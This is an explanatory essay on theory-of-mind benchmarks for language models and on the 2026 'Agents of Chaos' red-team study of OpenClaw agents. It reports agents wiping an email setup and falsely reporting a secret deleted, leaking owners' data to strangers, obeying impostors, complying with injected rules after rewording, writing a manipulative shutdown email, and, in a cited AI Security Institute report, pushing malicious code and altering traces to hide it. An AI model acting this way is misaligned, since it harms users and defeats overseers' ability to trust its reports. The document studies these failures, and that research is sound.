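Multiple-choice questions made the models look better than they were. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but when it had to give the motive in its own words, it scored 26% to 36%, depending on the scoring method. Reasoning helped the DeepSeek models on most types of question, but OpenAI's reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o. All nine models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *CogToM* (2026) tested 22 newer and older models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task and still found uneven performance and persistent weak spots.

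### Stating a belief and acting on it

A model can also answer a question about a character's belief correctly and then fail to use the answer. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model says whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question. A later version added GPT-5.

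| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

People were more consistent across the three questions. Scores far below 50% suggest a systematic error. The models probably answer based on what the story has told them instead of what Mary knows. The word "reasonable" may contribute, since it could also mean sensible given the facts, but that would not explain the errors about what she will do.

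Asking a model to reason first helped only partly. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would alert animal control, even though he doesn't know the snake is there. Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness worked much better. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment, though GPT-4o still reached only 42% on judgment. Shapira and her co-authors warned about this sort of help, because it gives away which fact matters.

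Other researchers have found the same gap. *DialToM* (2026) cites a second benchmark, RecToM, on which leading models tracked mental states but failed to apply them. Research on the problem was still continuing in October with *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026).

SimpleToM's models only answer questions about other people's actions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked at what models do themselves. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to it functional theory of mind. They measure the second by "regret", which is the reward the best possible player would have earned minus the reward the model earned:

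regret over T rounds = Σ (best reward in round t − model's reward in round t)

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player who always wins has a regret of 0, and one who plays at random has a regret of about 1 per round. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Even when the researchers told the newer Llama-3 70B what the opponent was about to do, its regret was 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned from a table of past results.

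A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had a regret of only 0.07 against the fixed opponents, but 0.91 against opponents that responded to its previous moves. It predicted the fixed opponents' moves correctly just 64% of the time. A model can therefore play well without predicting well, and vice versa. The table program's success is also a reason for caution about the term "functional theory of mind", because it shows that a program with no representation of beliefs can do well on this measure. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define the ability by the problem it solves and not by how a system solves it.

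A newer game depends more directly on what each player knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Two of the words each suited one profession, a third loosely suited both, and the fourth was a common word unrelated to either. The prompts told both players who knew what. If both players know both professions, they should choose the word that suits both. If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should choose the word that suits the second player's profession. If neither knows the other's profession, the unrelated word is best.

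Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly 100% of the time in the first two conditions. Most of the other 13 models did so only 20% to 30% of the time in the second, usually because the first player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to reflect on the other player's identity and knowledge. The researchers derived the expected choices by argument rather than from human play. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have favoured it.

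### How a model tracks who knows what

In all of these tests, researchers infer an ability from a model's outputs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked inside models to see whether they track beliefs systematically or rely on surface associations. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose internal states anyone can read and change. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and is instructed to answer "unknown" if that character could not know.

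The researchers ran the model on two related stories, copied its internal state at a particular word and layer from one run, and pasted it into the other. (A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before.) If the answer changed as their theory predicted, the copied state must have carried the relevant information. They concluded that the model works in roughly four steps:

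1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that belong with it.
3. When the question names a character and a container, it carries their marks to the end of the text and looks back for the drink stored with matching marks. This retrieves only the drink's own mark, such as "second".
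4. It uses that mark to look back again and fetch the word "coffee".

The paper calls each of these retrievals a "lookback". It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket.

The best evidence comes from an answer that neither story would normally produce. In the original story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, and the right answer is tea, which comes first. The team copied the internal state just before the answer from the second story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the state contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer". At that depth the state evidently meant "the first drink",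 and the model looked that up in the original story.

Other stories state who can see whom, for example that Bob can observe Carla's actions. In these stories, the team found another lookback, which connects that sentence to the question. Copying the relevant states from a story in which the character could see changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. The authors are less sure what information this link carries, because two characters are too few to tell. They report the same overall mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and on a separate set of stories called BigToM.

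This is good evidence against the simplest shortcut explanations, at least for these stories. A model that always assumed the character was wrong, or named the first drink it had read, would not respond to the swaps this way. But the procedure is not specific to minds, since the same steps could keep track of who owns which coat. The researchers expect lookbacks to matter for reasoning about text in general. They also caution that the findings describe computation and are not evidence of conscious reasoning or sentience.

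The stories leave out most of what made the stress test hard. Nothing moves after the characters fill their containers, so in the basic version a character may not know what a container holds but never has a false belief about it. The text also states who can see whom, whereas in the transparent-container stories a reader has to infer that the character will notice the object. An orderly lookup could still return the wrong answer if the model never infers that the character has seen anything. That would fit Pi and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 improved sharply once the story said the character recognised the contents. The lookback study cannot confirm this, because the researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly.

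## A 2026 trial of AI agents, and what it means for trust and deception

An agent is a language model with tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. A mistake like misjudging what Sally believes can lead it to send somebody's private email to a stranger, rather than just give a wrong answer. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six agents go wrong. Its 38 authors include Ullman and Sap from the earlier dispute.

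The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to chat, email and the files on a computer. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own simulated computer, where it could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Each also had an "owner" who had set it up and had authority over it, but other people could send it messages.

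The team did not try to measure how often agents fail, arguing that one example is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas showing that it is robust takes a great deal of evidence. Shapira and her 2023 co-authors made a similar argument about a single failed theory-of-mind task, but it works better here, because a security hole exists even if many people miss it. Several researchers failed to impersonate one agent's owner before someone found a way that worked.

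The paper describes sixteen cases, ten of them vulnerabilities. The researchers did not record every failed attack, so nobody can calculate how often the agents failed.

### The secret email

Shapira asked Ash, an AI agent owned by her co-author Chris Wendler, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that there was a secret, though not the password itself, by posting in a shared Discord channel that it would "reply silently via email only".

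Shapira asked Ash to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting messages and suggested partial remedies. When she kept pressing, it looked for other tools and raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account on its own machine. She asked for the reset, but Ash kept looking for alternatives before bringing it up again as the "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the reset was complete.

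Ash also said the secret was gone, but Wendler could still see the message on the email provider's website, because the reset was only local. Ash had lost access to email, which had taken a long time to set up, and Wendler had to reinstall it by hand. "You broke my toy," he wrote. According to the paper, Ash could have asked Shapira to change the password. The next day, when Wendler asked for a public summary of events, Ash posted a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which drew more attention to the secret.

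In *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, Tangermann quotes Shapira's comment to WIRED about the case: "I wasn't expecting that things would break so fast." Neither his article nor Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* mentions that Ash asked for confirmation or that Shapira approved the reset twice. Northeastern's article also says Ash reset "the entire email server", and the *Agents of Chaos* website, which Wendler built with an AI programming tool, says Ash destroyed the server. According to the paper, the reset was local, so the email survived.

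The missing details matter because they show that Ash checked with someone before the reset rather than rushing into it on its own initiative. But it asked the wrong person. Wendler, who stood to lose his agent's email, knew nothing about the plan.

### Helping whoever asks

Many of the other failures also came from agents serving whoever was talking to them. Doug and Mira listed, moved and handed over files for people who had no authority over them, even when the work did not help their owner. Ash gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them. Doug refused to arrange a meeting between a researcher and Doug's owner, but gave away the owner's private email address.

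Some agents handled a problem well once and badly the next time. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from its fictional owner's mail, but later disclosed the entire email with the number in it. Ash could tell that a researcher using Wendler's name on Discord was an impostor from the account's ID number, which was not Wendler's. On another occasion, it accepted an impostor using the same name and followed his orders to delete the files that held its memory and instructions. As with the altered stories of 2023, success in one version of a situation did not reliably predict success in another.

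### An impostor and a circular check

In another case, the agents reached the right conclusion but checked it badly. Gabriele Sarti, a co-author, emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents recognised this as attempted manipulation and refused to cooperate. They then asked for confirmation on Discord and accepted Andy's reply there, "I am still me, your creator," as proof.

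The reply proved nothing, because a thief in control of the account would have replied in the same way. The agents also treated their agreement as reassuring, and one called it "good redundancy". But both relied on the same Discord account, so their agreement added little. When Sarti offered other ways of proving who he was, Doug objected that this would let Sarti decide what counted as proof. The objection is sensible, but it would leave an owner who really had lost his accounts with no way to regain the agents' trust.

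The agents' check resembles the case of Clever Hans, though this comparison is an inference and does not come from the paper. Hans answered correctly as long as his questioner knew the answer, and the check gives the right result as long as Andy controls his account. But whether he controls it is what the agents needed to find out. Repeating the exchange while somebody else controls the account would be the equivalent of Pfungst's experiment.

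The likeness is partial, because the agents had other reasons to be suspicious. Mira noted that the email was urgent, appealed to authority and asked it to distrust established contacts, all common signs of fraud. The authors also concede in a footnote that a typical user with little security awareness might behave much the same way.

Other refusals look sounder. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, even when Shapira presented the task as a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter a stored email directly, though it shared storage with the mail server. In another case, an agent rejected more than 14 variations on an attempt to override its rules with fake commands and claims of authority. The authors suggest that it was responding to the meaning of the requests rather than their wording or format, which would be evidence that it wasn't relying on a simple shortcut.

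However, wording mattered a good deal elsewhere. When a researcher planted harmful instructions in a document that Ash used as a set of rules, Ash refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. A run of refusals is therefore limited evidence of how an agent will respond to a new version of the same attack.

### Social coherence and theory of mind

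Shapira and colleagues describe many of these problems as failures of "social coherence", meaning that an agent does not keep a consistent picture over time of itself, other people and the setting in which they are communicating. Ash's promise of a silent reply, made in a public channel, is one example. In a stranger case, Flux read its own messages in a shared channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code for comparison. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

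The authors write that several such failures "could be interpreted as" deficits in theory of mind (ToM), including losing track of what others know and misjudging who has authority. They leave open whether social coherence is necessary for functional theory of mind. Later, they say more definitely that their cases show that "brittle ToM can amplify misalignment in agentic systems", meaning that an agent with a weak grasp of others' minds can do more damage when it departs from what people want.

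The first, more cautious statement has better support, because several of the failures have other plausible causes. Ash may have misunderstood how email works, as a reader of the stress test's stories might misunderstand glass. When it accepted the impostor, it could not see its earlier conversation with him, and a person with no memory of the day before might be fooled too. The authors emphasise that a language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's text in the same stream, with no reliable way to tell which has authority. They also suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress explains why Ash agreed to one demand after another, and finally to leave the server, after a researcher said it had violated his privacy.

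The study was not designed to separate these causes. Pi and colleagues did so for the transparent containers by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. A similar test could ask an agent, just before it posts in a channel, who can read that channel. If it answered correctly and still posted the secret, it would show the gap between stating and acting that Gu and colleagues found in SimpleToM. A wrong answer would mean it had not worked out who could see the message. In one incident that hints at the first problem, Ash correctly diagnosed that Flux was reading its own messages but did not intervene.

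### False reports and deception

Agents wrongly reported other things as done besides the email. Ash told the researcher who had complained about his privacy that its record of him was gone. It had removed names from its memory files, but it could still access the conversation in which they appeared. It also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then replied to the next person who wrote, because it had no way to ignore messages. Mira promised to refuse a certain kind of request in future, but the researchers found no lasting note of this in its memory files.

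All of these statements were false or unreliable, but deception normally also requires that the speaker be trying to make somebody believe something the speaker takes to be untrue. Nothing in the paper's account of the email case shows such an aim. Once Ash had wiped its email setup, it could no longer see the message, so it may have wrongly concluded that the message was gone. It then wrote about the episode in public, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to hide it. This reading goes beyond the paper, whose authors make no claims about agents' inner states. They say they use words like "believed" and "refused" to refer only to an agent's observable behaviour and its own reports.

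Press coverage has been less careful. Tangermann cites the false reports as evidence that the agents would even "gaslight their human overlords", but the paper uses the term gaslighting to describe how a researcher treated Ash.

An agent came closest to deception when it was following instructions. A researcher had altered the document of rules to instruct Ash to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to that end. This is evidence that a model can write a message intended to influence a particular reader. But the goal came from the researcher, so the case does not show that Ash would have tried to manipulate anyone without the instruction.

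### Hagendorff's claim about deception

In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2024), Thilo Hagendorff made the stronger claim that models can deceive. He gave models short scenarios that gave them a reason to mislead somebody. GPT-4 behaved deceptively about 99% of the time in the simple scenarios. In harder ones, where the other person expected a lie, it did so about 71% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Earlier models had not shown this ability.

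The main text of the 2023 stress test contains no conclusion about deception, so applying its lesson to Hagendorff's results is an inference. Kosinski's results had looked much like Hagendorff's until other researchers altered his stories. A similar check on deception would include scenarios in which the other person can already see the truth, so lying is pointless. A model that tracks what the other person knows should answer differently in these scenarios, while a model that has only learned to choose a lie in such stories would not.

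Even a model that passed would have shown only that it can work out which statement would mislead. To find out whether it tends to mislead people in practice, researchers have to look at what agents do.

Some later evidence of this kind is more troubling than anything Ash did. Scientific American describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on agents running on newer models. One agent, which used Anthropic's Mythos 5, researched the maintainers of a real open-source program, invented online personas, and pushed a maintainer to accept malicious code. When somebody challenged it, it altered the traces of its actions to make them look harmless and considered returning under another name. The institute called such behaviour "potentially deceptive".

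Making past activity look harmless is better evidence of deception than a false report, because its obvious purpose is to change what somebody else believes. The agent may still have been imitating the many accounts of online fraud in its training data, without any general understanding of minds. That would matter for a claim about theory of mind, but the maintainer could be deceived either way.

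### When to trust an agent

The simplest practical conclusion is that users should check an agent's work rather than rely on its report. Wendler knew the email still existed because he saw it in the mailbox. Shapira and colleagues consider false reports especially risky in agents because people and other programs may base later decisions on them. Asking for approval is a useful safeguard only if the agent asks someone entitled to give it.

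Engineers can fix some of these problems. On Discord, for example, they could give an agent its owner's permanent account number as well as the owner's name, though this would be harder across several services. The authors are more pessimistic about fixing models' inability to separate instructions from other text, which they regard as a basic feature of how these systems work. They also leave open who is to blame when an agent does damage. In the email case, blame could fall on Shapira, who asked for the reset; on Wendler, who had not restricted access; or on the companies and programmers behind the model and OpenClaw.

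Shapira's comments to Northeastern University are about these questions of responsibility and design, not deception. She called looking for vulnerabilities "an excellent way to map the limits" of a system. She also said that "new classes of failure emerge" once agents have lasting memory, ways to communicate and the authority to act for somebody. Her colleague Christoph Riedl said that a user can rephrase a request if a chatbot misunderstands it, but that this is not enough once an agent has acted.

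It is less clear how far the results apply to other agents. The team ignored OpenClaw's security advice that an agent should not serve several users who do not trust one another, and gave the agents unrestricted use of their machines, which is not the default. The study therefore does not show how OpenClaw performs when people use it as recommended. However, not everyone uses it that way. Tangermann cites a security firm's finding that more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to attack over the internet.

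People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the features that would have let them work alone, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. An instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to refine because the agent kept answering the same messages. The study is therefore better evidence about assistants that many people can instruct than about AI systems pursuing their own plans.

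It also does not show which of the two models is safer. Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, appears in half of the sixteen cases, but researchers also tested it most. Both models have since had successors, which may resist these attacks better, although greater capability does not guarantee it. The AI Security Institute describes a competition in which participants tried 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules by feeding them malicious instructions. Just over 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3%. The organisers then tried some of the most effective attacks on 19 leading models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and more capable models were not much more resistant.

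*Agents of Chaos* does not provide figures like these. A low failure rate can be misleading, because if each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.
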